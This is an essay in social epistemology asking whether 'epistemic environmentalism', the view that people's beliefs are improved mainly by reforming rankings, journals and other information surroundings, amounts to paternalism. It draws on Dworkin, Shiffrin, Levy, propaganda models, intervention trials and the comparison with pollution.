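# Epistemic Environmentalism and the Charge of Paternalism

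## What is an epistemic environment, and what makes an act paternalistic?

Epistemic environmentalism is a view in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things through one another. Its defenders hold that what people believe depends heavily on surroundings they did not build and mostly cannot inspect. They conclude that anyone who wants people to have better beliefs should pay much more attention to assessing and improving those surroundings, and philosophers such as Shane Ryan and Neil Levy have proposed ways to do so. Advocates often compare this work to pollution control or road building. Critics suspect it of paternalism, that is, of trying to manage other people's thinking for their own good.

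Suppose a large search platform has its staff rate websites for reliability, and now places pages from badly rated sites much lower in its health results. One such page, which advises people with high blood pressure to give up their tablets and eat garlic, has dropped from third to fortieth. The platform has deleted nothing, so readers can still reach the page by scrolling far enough or typing in its address. A critic and a defender of the change agree on every fact about the ranking. The critic objects that the platform is deciding for readers what they should see. The defender replies that it is cleaning a supply everybody draws on, much as a water company filters a reservoir.

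A person's epistemic environment is everything outside them that affects what they come to know or believe. It includes newspapers, social media feeds, search rankings and even a phone map that shows some streets and leaves out others. It also includes institutions such as schools, courts and scientific journals, whose rules settle what pupils learn, what a jury hears and which findings are published. Language is part of it too, because having an ordinary word for a condition lets a patient ask a neighbour about it, and without the word they may not realise there is anything to ask. The environment also contains signs of expertise, such as a degree or the name of a journal. Most readers cannot check a claim about blood pressure themselves and have to judge the person who makes it, which is why a fake journal with a convincing title can do so much damage. The environment does not include what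 people bring with them, such as memory, patience, intelligence and prejudice.

### Dworkin's three conditions

Most discussions of paternalism start from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition, which has changed over the years. His 1972 essay *Paternalism* defined it roughly as interfering with a person's liberty of action for reasons that concern only that person's good. Others soon described cases that this definition missed. In an example from Bernard Gert and Charles Culver, a patient refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, falls unconscious, and is given one anyway. The doctor has overruled the patient but has not interfered with any action, because an unconscious patient is not doing anything. A doctor who lies to a patient poses a similar problem. Dworkin gives that example as the reason for speaking of autonomy, roughly governing one's own life, and not just liberty,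 in a chapter of *New Perspectives on Paternalism and Health Care* (2015).

The current version stands in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an entry that Dworkin wrote. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing (or omitting) Z if and only if:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- Y has not consented;
- X acts only because X believes that Z will make Y better off, or will serve Y's interests, values or good in some other way.

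Dworkin finds interference the hardest condition to define. The clear cases are threatening force, lying, withholding information that someone has a right to, and imposing requirements. Moving a page from third place to fortieth looks more like a nudge than like any of these. A nudge changes how options appear so that one response becomes more likely, without removing the others. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Dworkin doubts that nudges as such count as interference, since a warning on a cigarette packet, for example, takes no liberty away from the smoker.

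The critic can answer that the smoker at least sees the warning, whereas a reader who never scrolls to the fortieth result doesn't know what is there. Dworkin mentions a relevant test, on which an influence limits someone's autonomy if they would reject it on finding out about it, and it would then stop working on them. But on this test, whether a change to a ranking interferes with autonomy depends on the reader. Someone who came to find out what doctors recommend would probably be glad of the change, so it would leave their autonomy alone, but the same change would interfere with the autonomy of a convinced herbalist, who would not welcome it.

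It is also unclear whether readers were ever entitled to find the garlic page in third place. Dworkin asks whether a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal limits his liberty or autonomy at all, since the pills are hers. The platform could make a similar point about its own ranking, and every ranking has to put some page in fortieth place.

Consent is easier. The platform asked nobody. Dworkin requires only that consent be absent, so a reader who never noticed the change counts just as much as one who protests. The platform might point to its terms of service, but a person who accepts those has agreed to see some ranking or other, which is a long way from agreeing to this one. (A group that adopts a rule to bind all its own members is a harder case.)

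The remaining condition is that the staff made the change only because they believed it would be good for the reader. They may well have thought about readers who stop their tablets and have a stroke, but they may also have thought about regulators, advertisers and the platform's reputation. If those other reasons influenced them, the change is not paternalistic on a strict reading of Dworkin's definition. Dworkin remarked in 1972 that pure examples are hard to find because almost any piece of legislation has several kinds of reason behind it, and the encyclopedia entry leaves open whether the condition is too strong. The condition is easy to avoid meeting, since a platform could make sure it always had some further reason for its changes.

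Dworkin's distinction between pure and impure paternalism is more useful to the critic. Suppose a government bans the manufacture of cigarettes. It restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, so it seems to be preventing harm to others. That is about the least controversial ground for a law. Dworkin still calls the justification paternalistic, because smokers who have the relevant information consent to the harm. He contrasts this with stopping a factory from polluting the air.

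The platform, too, demotes a publisher to protect readers. Whether that resembles the cigarette ban depends on what the readers know. Someone who understands that the garlic page contradicts medical advice, and wants it anyway, is in the smoker's position. Someone who mistakes it for a hospital's page has not consented to the risk in any serious sense, and is closer to John Stuart Mill's traveller, who is about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. Mill allowed a bystander to seize the traveller. But on the view now called soft paternalism, we hold people back to find out whether they know about the danger, and let them go on if they do. The platform holds readers back by lowering the page's rank, but never finds out what they know. A warning label next to the result would be closer to what Mill had in mind.

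### Shiffrin and the substitution of judgement

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, thinks that paternalism should not be defined by appeal to a person's own good. Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* quotes Shiffrin's definition in full. On this definition, A acts paternalistically towards B when three conditions hold. First, A's conduct aims to affect B or B's sphere of legitimate agency, meaning the matters that are properly B's to control. Second, A's judgement or agency replaces B's on a matter that concerns B's interests or otherwise lies within B's control. Third, A acts on the view that A's judgement or agency is, or is likely to be, better than B's in some respect. The substitution of judgement is central to this definition, and A can act paternalistically without trying to do B any good.

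In one of Shiffrin's examples, a person at a talk haltingly begins to ask a question, and an excited colleague breaks in and puts the point far more eloquently. The colleague cares about the point and has no particular wish to help the questioner, but Shiffrin still counts the interruption as paternalism because the question was the questioner's to ask. Shiffrin takes the offence to be a failure to respect a competent adult's capacity to judge and act, or their right to be in charge of their own affairs. The example makes this easier to see because very little is at stake.

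Dworkin's and Shiffrin's accounts of paternalism differ on the case of a park ranger who can refuse permission to climb a steep and dangerous path. The ranger tells a climber that people may take whatever risks they like with their own lives, but refuses permission because the climber might die and leave a grieving spouse. Dworkin does not count this as paternalism, since the ranger's reason is harm to somebody else. Shiffrin does, because the ranger has taken over a decision that climbers ordinarily make for themselves, namely how much risk to run when someone at home would mourn them. Shiffrin's verdict seems more convincing, since the ranger's stated respect for people's choices means little to a climber who is still not allowed to climb.

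This matters for the ranking because its defender's most natural reply is that bad health pages also hurt people who don't read them, so the platform is not acting only for the reader's own good. If true, this reply answers the charge of paternalism under Dworkin's definition, but it leaves the main issue open under Shiffrin's, since the ranger could also point to a third party.

The critic still has to show that the platform took over a decision that belonged to readers. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, lists matters that plausibly fall within a person's own sphere, including mental and physical health, education and political affiliation. Sheintul's own definition of paternalism combines taking over someone's agency with a concern for their good. How to treat one's own blood pressure clearly belongs on such a list, but the order of results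 on somebody else's website does not obviously belong there. Readers of the new ranking still make up their own minds about garlic, though with different material in front of them. Shiffrin's definition does not by itself settle whether this replaces their judgement or only influences it. The requirement about superior judgement is easier for the critic to meet, because the platform does think that its staff rate health sites better than most readers would. It may be right, but that would not stop its act from counting as paternalistic under this definition.

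Grill (2015), in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, argues that substituting one's judgement for another person's is a problem only when it leads to a limit on liberty. He imagines an acquaintance who regards friendliness as a weakness and thinks that Grill should show less of it. Grill stays friendly, hoping to draw the acquaintance out of isolation. He has acted on his own view of what is good for someone else, against that person's view, and nobody has grounds for complaint. If he is right, the dispute about the ranking returns to interference and its difficulties. Shiffrin could reply that Grill's friendliness is his own to give, so the example does not involve the acquaintance's sphere. That seems right, but her account then relies on the idea of a sphere much as Dworkin's relied on liberty, and that idea is no more precise.

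Cornell agrees with Shiffrin that an act can be paternalistic without aiming at anyone's benefit, and that paternalism is offensive because it is insulting. For Cornell, however, the insult comes from what the act expresses about the other person, whatever the actor's private motive. On that view, the platform's wording could matter a good deal, because "sorted by accuracy" implies less about readers' competence than "hidden for your protection", even if the pages appear in the same order.

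### Paternalism about inquiry

Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* uses Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's definition of epistemic paternalism. A practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to conduct inquiry however they see fit, does so without consulting them, and is meant, "exclusively or not", to make them epistemically better off. This is usually taken to mean making them more likely to gain and keep true beliefs. Courts practice epistemic paternalism when they keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury, because the jurors reason better without the information and justice benefits as well.

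Ahlstrom-Vij's "exclusively or not" drops Dworkin's "only", which makes a large difference. The ranking change meets Ahlstrom-Vij's definition fairly easily if better-informed readers are among the platform's aims, but it hardly counts as paternalism on Dworkin's. A critic who shows that the platform practises epistemic paternalism has therefore not yet shown that it is paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, though the shared word suggests otherwise. The publisher's summary of the essay collection *Epistemic Paternalism Reconsidered* (2020) uses the term even more loosely, describing the subject as manipulation of the conditions of inquiry without consent, with no mention of whose good the manipulator has in view.

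### Two terms from economics

The defender's idea of a shared supply draws heavily on the economic concept of an externality. An externality is a harm or benefit of an act that falls on people who did not choose it, as factory smoke falls on the neighbours. Suppose parents read on another page in the search results that vitamins protect children from measles as well as a vaccine does. Parents who believe this and skip the vaccine put other people's children at risk, even though those families never saw the page.

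A public good is something that is hard to exclude anyone from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Street lighting is the textbook case. The general trustworthiness of search results comes close, because when the first few results are usually sound, every user can rely on them without making them less useful to others.

These terms give the defender a good account of the measles page. The garlic page is harder, because most of the harm falls on the person who chose to follow its advice. The defender can still argue that readers need to be able to trust the ranking as a whole, and that a platform cannot maintain that trust while leaving bad pages near the top. To the herbalist this will sound like the park ranger, who could also cite someone else's interests. This leaves open whether appealing to a shared supply answers the critic or only changes the subject.

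## What do epistemic environmentalists want to change?

Whether the idea of a shared supply answers the critic depends partly on what environmentalists propose, and their proposals differ a good deal. According to *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* (Levy, 2025), they all prefer improving the epistemic environment to teaching critical thinking or intellectual virtues. Demoting the garlic page would be one way to do this. Others include a public list of dishonest experts and new rules for scientific journals.

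### Ryan's register

*Epistemic environmentalism* (Ryan 2018) presents the view as a framework for applied epistemology and argues for a register of epistemic polluters. The register would list experts and certain testifying institutions for dishonest testimony, and being listed would itself be the penalty. Ryan justifies the register by the special role these speakers play in the epistemic environment, presumably because laypeople have to take their word.

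In the Irish Times interview *How do we create the right ‘environment’ for public debate?*, Ryan adds elected representatives to the list and describes the sanction as "very mild". It is for people who "knowingly tell falsehoods", so it would not apply to honest mistakes. That makes the register much narrower than the pollution it is named after. If a sincere herbalist with no standing as an expert wrote the garlic page, the register would not cover it, though the page would harm its readers just as much as a lie would.

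Ryan's other suggestions in the interview would apply to such pages. Platforms could flag news by its source, with green for RTÉ (Ireland's public broadcaster), amber for an unknown outlet and red for one that regularly publishes inaccurate news. They could also link each story to a page that discusses its accuracy. Ryan calls these measures mitigation and thinks they are easier to defend than sanctions because they stop nobody from speaking. He also sees a role for the state, which already punishes false advertising, libel and perjury. But these laws are an imperfect precedent for flagging outlets, because a court that convicts someone of perjury has examined particular statements, while a red flag marks everything an outlet publishes, including what is true.

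### Standards for an environment

The framework has since gained a general procedure. The environmentalist assesses how a particular environment helps or hinders the people in it, then looks for changes that would bring them more knowledge or understanding. This first requires deciding where the environment ends, so *An Epistemic Environmentalist Analysis, From Twitter to X* (2025) counts only what lies "within a determined boundary". The assessment draws on cognitive science, which has shown how much thinking depends on things outside the head, such as the layout of a control panel or the way a team divides its work.

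The procedure also has to allow for side effects. Some towns paint pedestrian crossings to look like solid objects in the road, which makes drivers slow down. Drivers who know about the trick may come to distrust their eyes and mistake a real obstacle for paint.

In *Environmental epistemology*, Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks (2024) try to supply a standard for assessing epistemic environments. They argue that an environment can itself meet or fail epistemic norms, whether or not anybody is at fault. A house that loses its only bathroom in a lightning fire is a bad house, but the architect did nothing wrong. Similarly, pupils may learn nothing because loud music drowns out the lesson, even though they are attentive and the teacher is competent.

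Their norms are of two kinds:

- Specific norms come from an environment's function. A school for car mechanics exists to pass on the skills of the trade, so it should have teachers who possess them and a room in which students can hear.
- General norms apply to every environment that has an epistemic function. The main one is that an environment whose function is to deceive its occupants on a massive scale is unhealthy. A more tentative one is that an environment's functions should be consistent with one another.

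An environment is epistemically healthy to the extent that it satisfies the norms that apply to it. Norms specific to each type of environment would not be enough, because a well-designed centre for converting people to a cult might satisfy all of its own. Consent doesn't affect whether an environment is healthy, so a deceptive one is unhealthy even if people want to live in it. If a design would break one of these norms, that is a reason not to build it, though other reasons can outweigh it. Whoever controls an existing environment has some duty to improve it.

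These norms don't give a very definite answer about the search platform. If the function of its health results is to inform people about treatments, the garlic page in third place counts against it. But the company may say that the function is to show people whatever they are most likely to click on, and by that standard the old ranking was doing well. The general norms don't settle the matter, since returning popular pages is hardly massive deception. Amico-Korby and colleagues hold that an environment gets its functions from the people who build, maintain and occupy it, and those people may well disagree about what the health results are for.

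### Levy on the signs of expertise

Levy's *Bad Beliefs* (2022) offers the fullest account of what has gone wrong. It concerns people who reject the relevant authorities' views, on vaccines or climate change for example, even though those views or the evidence are widely available. Levy thinks most of these people reason much as everyone else does. Similarly, a tourist whose map pranksters have altered gets lost without making any mistake in reasoning.

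Levy's argument begins with a layperson who hears two apparent experts disagree and has to decide which to trust. Philosophers have proposed judging them by their credentials, track record, skill in answering objections, intellectual honesty and agreement with other experts. He accepts that these are the right signs and that ordinary people know them, but so do people who want to look like experts.

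Opponents of climate science, for instance, set up a Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change. Its reports copied the format and sections of those from the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses the science. Drug companies worked with Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Predatory journals publish poor research for a fee, and academics cannot always identify them. Levy thinks the Frontiers group of journals looks legitimate, and has published in it, but one of its journals carried an article linking vaccines to autism.

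The remaining signs of expertise are not much more reliable. A practised debater can raise more objections than an opponent has time to answer. Each side accuses the other of dishonesty, and a consensus will not persuade someone who suspects universities of keeping dissenters out. Respectable institutions add to the problem. One Malaysian university urged its staff to cite one another, which would raise their apparent standing. Journals prefer positive findings, which can make new treatments look better than they are.

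The philosopher Eric Winsberg is more hopeful. He thinks laypeople can at least check how a consensus came about, and that the climate consensus holds up well because it draws on many disciplines and has survived well-funded attacks. Levy replies that climate deniers also draw on several disciplines and have their own panel. He believes their institutions are much less substantial than those of real climate science, but he knows this only because people he trusts have told him. This reply is fair, and also makes it harder to see how anyone outside a field could tell whether a clean-up of the epistemic environment had succeeded.

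### How sound studies can mislead

Industry money can mislead people even when the research is sound. Tobacco companies funded much legitimate research on other causes of cancer, such as genetics and indoor pollution, which drew attention away from cigarettes. They also publicised independent studies that suited them, and in 1954 their research committee sent a pamphlet of this kind to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Levy cites modelling by the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall to show how effective these tactics can be. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) sets out the model in full.

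In the model, scientists compare two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55 or 45 per cent. In each round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share the results with their colleagues, and everyone revises their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Policymakers start out doubtful about B and run no tests themselves, but they hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist sees every result and, without inventing or altering any, forwards only those that make B look worse than A.

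Arithmetic shows why this works. Under Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. Suppose ten scientists try B ten times each. On average they get 55 successes and 45 failures, a surplus of 10. But about a quarter of these studies will show more failures than successes by chance, and together those studies have a deficit of about 8. A policymaker who listens to five of the scientists gets a surplus of 5 from them and a deficit of 8 from the propagandist, and so grows more doubtful about B with every round. A policymaker who listens to all ten gets a surplus of 10, which outweighs the deficit, and slowly comes to believe that B is better.

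The simulations behave similarly. Policymakers lag only slightly behind the scientists when there is no propagandist, but a propagandist can make them almost certain of the false view while the scientists converge on the true one. Larger studies protect policymakers, because a study that tried B a thousand times would almost never give a misleading result. Adding more scientists may not help, since policymakers who keep listening to the same few get no benefit, while the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from. A propagandist who pays for original research does best by splitting it into many tiny studies and publishing only those that favor the false view. Even a well-meaning journalist who reports one result for each side slows the policymakers' acceptance of B.

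Part of the effect comes from policymakers counting a study twice, once when its author reports it and again when the propagandist does. When Weatherall and colleagues ran the model without double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern remained. More importantly, the model assumes that policymakers take the forwarded studies at face value. Someone who knew that the sender passed on only unfavourable results would learn very little from receiving one. The tobacco companies avoided this problem by working through a committee with a scientific-sounding name. But people can learn to ask who chose a set of studies and how, so the model does not rule out a remedy aimed at individuals. It also gives little support to Ryan's register, since this propagandist never tells a falsehood.

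### Lost trust and collective repair

Levy argues that once people know about deceptions like the fake Elsevier journals, it is rational for them to trust scientific institutions somewhat less. The exposure of those journals made real academic journals look less trustworthy too. Honest researchers therefore lose credibility because of other people's deceptions, and laypeople can reasonably discount their findings given what is publicly known.

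Being well informed protects people only partly. Naomi Oreskes, co-author of *Merchants of Doubt*, a history of these campaigns, admits that in the early 1990s she taught students "both sides" of the acid rain debate. One side came from a soil scientist whose claims other researchers had already refuted.

Individuals cannot repair this on their own, because epistemic pollution is a collective action problem. Most people would be better off if everyone stopped polluting, but anyone who stops alone loses out and makes almost no difference. A researcher who refuses to exaggerate a finding, for example, loses attention to those who do exaggerate. Some polluters, such as the owners of predatory journals, would rather go on polluting. Levy concludes that reducing epistemic pollution "will almost certainly require some degree of coercion", from governments or from other institutions that can penalize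 those who won't cooperate.

Levy's remedies are mostly reforms of science. He wants the scientific community to agree on a list of illegitimate journals. Universities would then refuse to pay those journals' fees, and researchers would get no credit for publishing in them. The librarian Jeffrey Beall kept such a list alone until 2016, and pressure from publishers seems to have contributed to its closure. This is one reason Levy wants a collective body to keep the list. He also wants journals to publish failed replications and to require researchers to register their hypotheses and methods in advance. The United States and the European Union could tie research funding to responsible dealings with the media.

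Levy has more confidence in self-regulation by scientific bodies than in governments, which often ignore experts once a question becomes political. He also expects slow progress, because people who distrust an institution tend to distrust its reforms. The coercion in these proposals would fall on researchers, universities and publishers, and readers would hardly notice it. But he favours changing the cues that lead people to trust one source over another, too. He accepts that this is close to nudging, which he defends.

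### The moderate and radical versions

In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) distinguish two forms of the view. The moderate form, which they hold, puts environmental measures first because they achieve more. They compare false belief to obesity. People in many countries have become heavier because cheap, unhealthy food now surrounds them, not because they have become less virtuous about food. Changing what surrounds them will do more than urging them to eat better. Dietary advice still has a place, as do lessons in critical thinking, as long as nobody expects too much of either.

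The radical form, which Simpson and Handfield attribute to Levy, adds that people who defer to the authorities in their own community already believe rationally. If so, there is little point in trying to make them reason better, and only the environment needs repair. They reply that the case for environmental measures does not depend on this claim, which may even undermine it. Somebody has to decide which journals go on the list, and that person will need the critical skills that the radical view treats as unimportant.

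Levy denies ever recommending uncritical deference. He thinks that people learn to judge whom to trust as they grow up, and that most already do it well, so further training could bring "very marginal improvements" at best. In *It's our epistemic environment, not our attitude toward truth, that matters*, he adds that fewer people hold clearly false beliefs than surveys suggest. Yet in *Bad Beliefs* he also expects better education to improve people's beliefs somewhat. In practice, he and his critics would have much the same spending priorities. Their remaining disagreement is partly about rationality and partly about the empirical question of how much good training can do.

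### What the trials found

Levy says that teaching critical thinking has "small and short-lived benefits", citing 2017 work by Hugo Mercier and colleagues. He adds that better-educated Republicans in the United States are less likely than other Republicans to accept the scientific consensus on climate change. This second point is weaker evidence because it concerns general education among supporters of one party, from which we can infer little about the effects of a course in judging sources.

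Some newer evidence supports his view. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a review of school programmes that taught adolescents to appraise health claims. The programmes generally brought short-term gains in knowledge and skill. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, studied inoculation, which teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques such as emotional language. People get better at spotting these techniques when a test prompts them to, but, as the title indicates, the training had limited effect in a social media feed.

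Other evidence is more favourable to training. Across 49 experiments on media literacy, with about 81,000 participants, the average benefit was 0.60 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect, and courses with several sessions worked better than single sessions. That is hard to reconcile with "very marginal". But the usual way of scoring such experiments, by the gap between ratings of true and false news, may be misleading. Altay and Pfänder point out in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* that this gap depends on both the ability to tell true news from false and a general tendency to believe or doubt. Suppose someone rates true headlines 5 and false ones 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and then becomes two points more suspicious of everything. The true headlines fall to 3 but the false ones can fall only to 1, so the gap shrinks even though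 the person's ability to tell them apart may not have changed.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared training directly with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether a claim is true. The study randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups. One group got no briefing, another got the accuracy prompt, and a third got the full training, which described 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in false claims, gave some practice in spotting them, and warned that persuasive language does not make a claim false. Participants then rated 20 claims from 1 to 7. The table shows the change, in points, in the gap between their ratings of true and false claims, compared with no briefing. It includes 95 per cent confidence intervals where the study reports them.

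| | All claims | Unfamiliar claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | +0.12 (−0.22 to 0.46) | +0.07 (−0.29 to 0.43) |
| Full training | +0.23 (not significant) | +0.42 (0.03 to 0.80) |

Neither measure clearly helped overall. The training helped with claims that participants found unfamiliar, where Levy thinks laypeople depend most on their surroundings, without lowering belief in true claims. On those unfamiliar claims, it outperformed the prompt by 0.35 points, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Participants rated the claims straight after the lesson, so the study did not test whether the benefit lasts. In a German trial with 2,666 adults, two other kinds of media-literacy training brought small improvements, but two weeks later the trained groups no longer did measurably better than the untrained group, which had also improved.

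It is also debatable whether an accuracy prompt counts as an environmental measure. A platform can show one to everybody, but it works only if people can judge accuracy once reminded to, as *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) points out. The great advantage of prompts is that they can reach many people. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) reports randomised trials with about 33 million Facebook users and 76,000 Twitter users. According to the newsletter article *what we know about reducing misinformation*, the prompts reduced resharing of misinformation by about 6 per cent. The effect on any one person is small, but an advertisement was enough to produce it.

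Ranking is a clearer case, because readers do not have to do anything. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports an experiment in which 585 people saw imitations of Reddit's popular feed, with the same post in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would engage with it by about 40 per cent. If half would have engaged with it at the top, about 38 per cent would do so lower down. The move did not change how relevant, trustworthy or good people thought the post was, and few said that its position had influenced them. If health searches work the same way, many fewer people will read the garlic page once it is demoted, but those who do will trust it as much as before.

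These results do not show which approach works better. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of research on health misinformation, warns that comparisons of different interventions have used different methods and so are not side-by-side tests. The outcomes also differ, since training studies usually measure what people believe, while the ranking and advertising experiments measured what people clicked on or shared. The moderate view has decent support on cost and reach but less on the size of the effect, and the result for unfamiliar claims counts against any version of it that says training has nothing to offer. None of these trials tested the reforms of journals and research funding that Levy puts first. The case for those reforms still rests on his argument and on models like the one about the two treatments.

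## How well does the comparison with pollution and public infrastructure hold?

Levy argues for coercion by treating misleading information as a kind of pollution that makes the environment worse at leading people to true beliefs. Governments control physical pollution without each person's consent, and there are four familiar reasons to let them. The harm reaches people who did not choose it. It builds up, so many minor contributions together do great damage. People cannot avoid exposure by acting alone, and being careful gives them little protection. If fake journals resemble lead in drinking water in these respects, there is a similar case for controlling them.

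### Lead pipes and fake journals

Most people who drink lead from old pipes had no part in choosing them. Cities and builders laid the pipes generations ago, and the young children whom lead harms most had no say in the matter. Fake journals also harm bystanders. A doctor who mistakes an advertisement for a peer-reviewed article may prescribe a worse drug to patients who have never heard of the journal. The loss of trust that Levy describes also harms honest researchers.

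Lead accumulates in the body, mainly in the bones, where it can stay for decades. Fake journals presumably cause distrust to accumulate. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) treats trust as a stock that everybody depends on, like the fish in a fishery. In its model, heavy consumption of unreliable content depletes trust, which does not automatically recover. In the economic model of *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025), persistent pollution can push a society into a "low-trust poverty trap". The likeness between trust and fish is an assumption of the commons model, not a finding. A laboratory can measure the lead in a child's blood, but there is no comparable way to measure how much distrust one fake journal has caused.

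Avoiding exposure is less clear-cut, even for lead. A household can fit a filter if someone knows about the danger and can afford one, but lead has no taste or smell, so many people drink it without knowing. A cautious reader can likewise stick to a few famous journals. But most people never read journals; they hear about research from doctors, newspapers and relatives, and can't filter the research those sources rely on.

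Careful reading is also a weak defence against a convincing fake journal. According to Social Science Space, many fake journals have professional websites, links to past volumes and the digital identifiers that real papers carry. An academic writing there concluded that the only sure test might be to show that a journal publishes junk, and set out to do so. Few readers could run that test for every article they come across.

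Some kinds of care even do harm. Alice Fleerackers, Laura Moorhead and Juan Pablo Alperin studied how health, science and environmental journalists deal with predatory journals. EASE's *I'd Like to Think I'd Be Able to Spot One* (2025) reports that the journalists thought such journals fooled their colleagues but would never fool them. They favoured prestigious titles when checking journals and tended to exclude open-access journals and research from developing countries, so their caution harms honest but little-known researchers.

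Levy (2022) discusses some unusual deceptions and argues that the people who fell for them had behaved responsibly. But in *Response to Commentators*, Levy says that we are "reasonably good at detecting deception", and most vulnerable when we have no other relevant information and no motive to check. A patient reading about an unfamiliar drug fits that description quite well, but someone who hears a false rumour about their own street does not, and in that case individual care may work well.

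The comparison holds fairly well for fake journals, but not necessarily for everything people call epistemic pollution. The garlic page mainly harms those who follow its advice, and a reader can check that advice with a pharmacist in five minutes. The page would be much more like lead pollution if it had copied the design of a hospital's website.

### Measuring lead and judging claims

Chemists can agree on how much lead is in a glass of water even if they disagree about everything else, but no instrument measures whether an article is pollution. Anyone who calls the page recommending garlic instead of tablets pollution has already decided that garlic is no substitute for the tablets. When the dispute is about abortion or immigration, the label may also presuppose a moral judgement, and so present one side's conclusion as if it were a measurement.

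The philosopher Andrew Buzzell, who takes the ecological comparison further than Ryan or Levy, points out that ordinary pollution is not simply a laboratory result either. On his analysis, calling something a pollutant involves four claims:

- It is new to the environment, or present in new quantities, usually because of something people did.
- Above some level, it does significant harm.
- Above some level, the harm threatens a larger interest, such as the survival of bees in general and not just of a few bees.
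- Above some level of contribution, it is justifiable to make people change their behaviour.

A legal limit on lead reflects a decision about how much risk to tolerate and how much to spend on avoiding it, a decision that can't be made from chemistry alone. Buzzell draws here on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who discussed a truck whose fumes push a city's air just past the harmful level, though its driver has done no more than the other drivers. Feinberg concluded that such a contribution is wrongful only if it violates an existing scheme that sets who may emit how much.

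This narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. People can agree on how much lead there is even when they disagree about the right limit. When they disagree about a health claim, they have no neutral measurement to start from.

Fake journals allow a better answer, because we can identify them without deciding whether what they publish is true. The Elsevier publications would have been advertisements disguised as journals even if every drug in them had worked. Whether a journal sends papers to reviewers and who pays for it are ordinary questions of fact. Some cases are still borderline, as the disputes over Beall's list showed. This answer applies only to deception about where a claim comes from, so, like Ryan's register, it would not cover a sincere herbalist's page.

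### Harm that depends on belief

Lead damages a child's brain whatever the child's parents believe about lead, but a misleading article about garlic harms its readers only if they believe it and decide to act on it. That decision is a large part of why most legal systems treat persuading people differently from poisoning them.

However, readers can judge only by the signs available to them, and a polluter can spoil those signs. Buzzell's example is the honeybee, which finds flowers by their scent. Nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust alter the scent, so a healthy bee may fail to find the flower. A fake journal can similarly mislead a reader who reasonably treats peer review as a sign of quality.

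Fakes also harm people who are not fooled. Buzzell describes an online discussion that turned into an argument about whether a document was a real preprint (a paper released before peer review) or a blog post formatted to look like one. The participants were alert, but they still lost time they had meant to spend on the subject.

Even so, people can respond to misleading information by learning how it is produced, an option bees do not have. Someone who learns that drug companies have produced imitation journals can start asking who paid for an article, whereas learning about lead does not remove it from the blood. The training trials suggest that such instruction has modest effects, but a regulator who removes an item without first trying to warn people about it still owes them an explanation that a water company would not owe.

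### The bacterial theory of stomach ulcers

Experts may also reject a view that turns out to be true. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, and often on stress. Researchers had also been pursuing a bacterial explanation since the nineteenth century. According to Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, neither theory had achieved a breakthrough or suffered a severe refutation until a large study appeared in 1954. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) examines the usual account, which is that this study led researchers to abandon the bacterial theory. They abandoned it too early, since the main cause of ulcers is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Levy reports, citing the philosopher Kevin Zollman, that some doctors had supported fines for people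 who advocated the bacterial theory.

If a public board in 1960 had been in charge of removing medical claims that conflicted with expert opinion, it would probably have removed the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, in good faith and on the best advice.

People make mistakes about physical substances too. For centuries they sweetened wine with a lead compound. But if a city wrongly removes a harmless substance from its water, scientists can still study the substance and discover the mistake. If a board wrongly suppresses a theory and the research supporting it, the mistake becomes harder to discover.

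Levy does not think the ulcer case shows that scientists should reconsider their theories whenever they meet an awkward result. Such results are common, and few turn out to be important. He also sets a demanding standard for a reliable consensus: all the relevant disciplines must have tested it over a long period. He thinks climate science meets this standard and early thinking about the Covid-19 pandemic did not. The standard would have helped the board only if the board could have told that the acid theory fell short of it, which would not have been obvious after several decades of general acceptance.

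Here too, judging a claim by how it was produced is safer than judging it by its content. A rule against misinformation might have affected the doctors who revived the bacterial theory of ulcers in the 1980s, but a rule against fake journals would not have, because they worked in a hospital and published in *The Lancet*.

### Joshi's epistemic spillovers

A regulator can go wrong even when it removes something misleading because, as Hrishikesh Joshi argues in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025), pieces of evidence interact. Hiding one may correct the belief the regulator had in mind but damage another it had not considered. Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover, using economists' other word for an externality. Unlike factory smoke, it can harm the person the regulator was trying to help.

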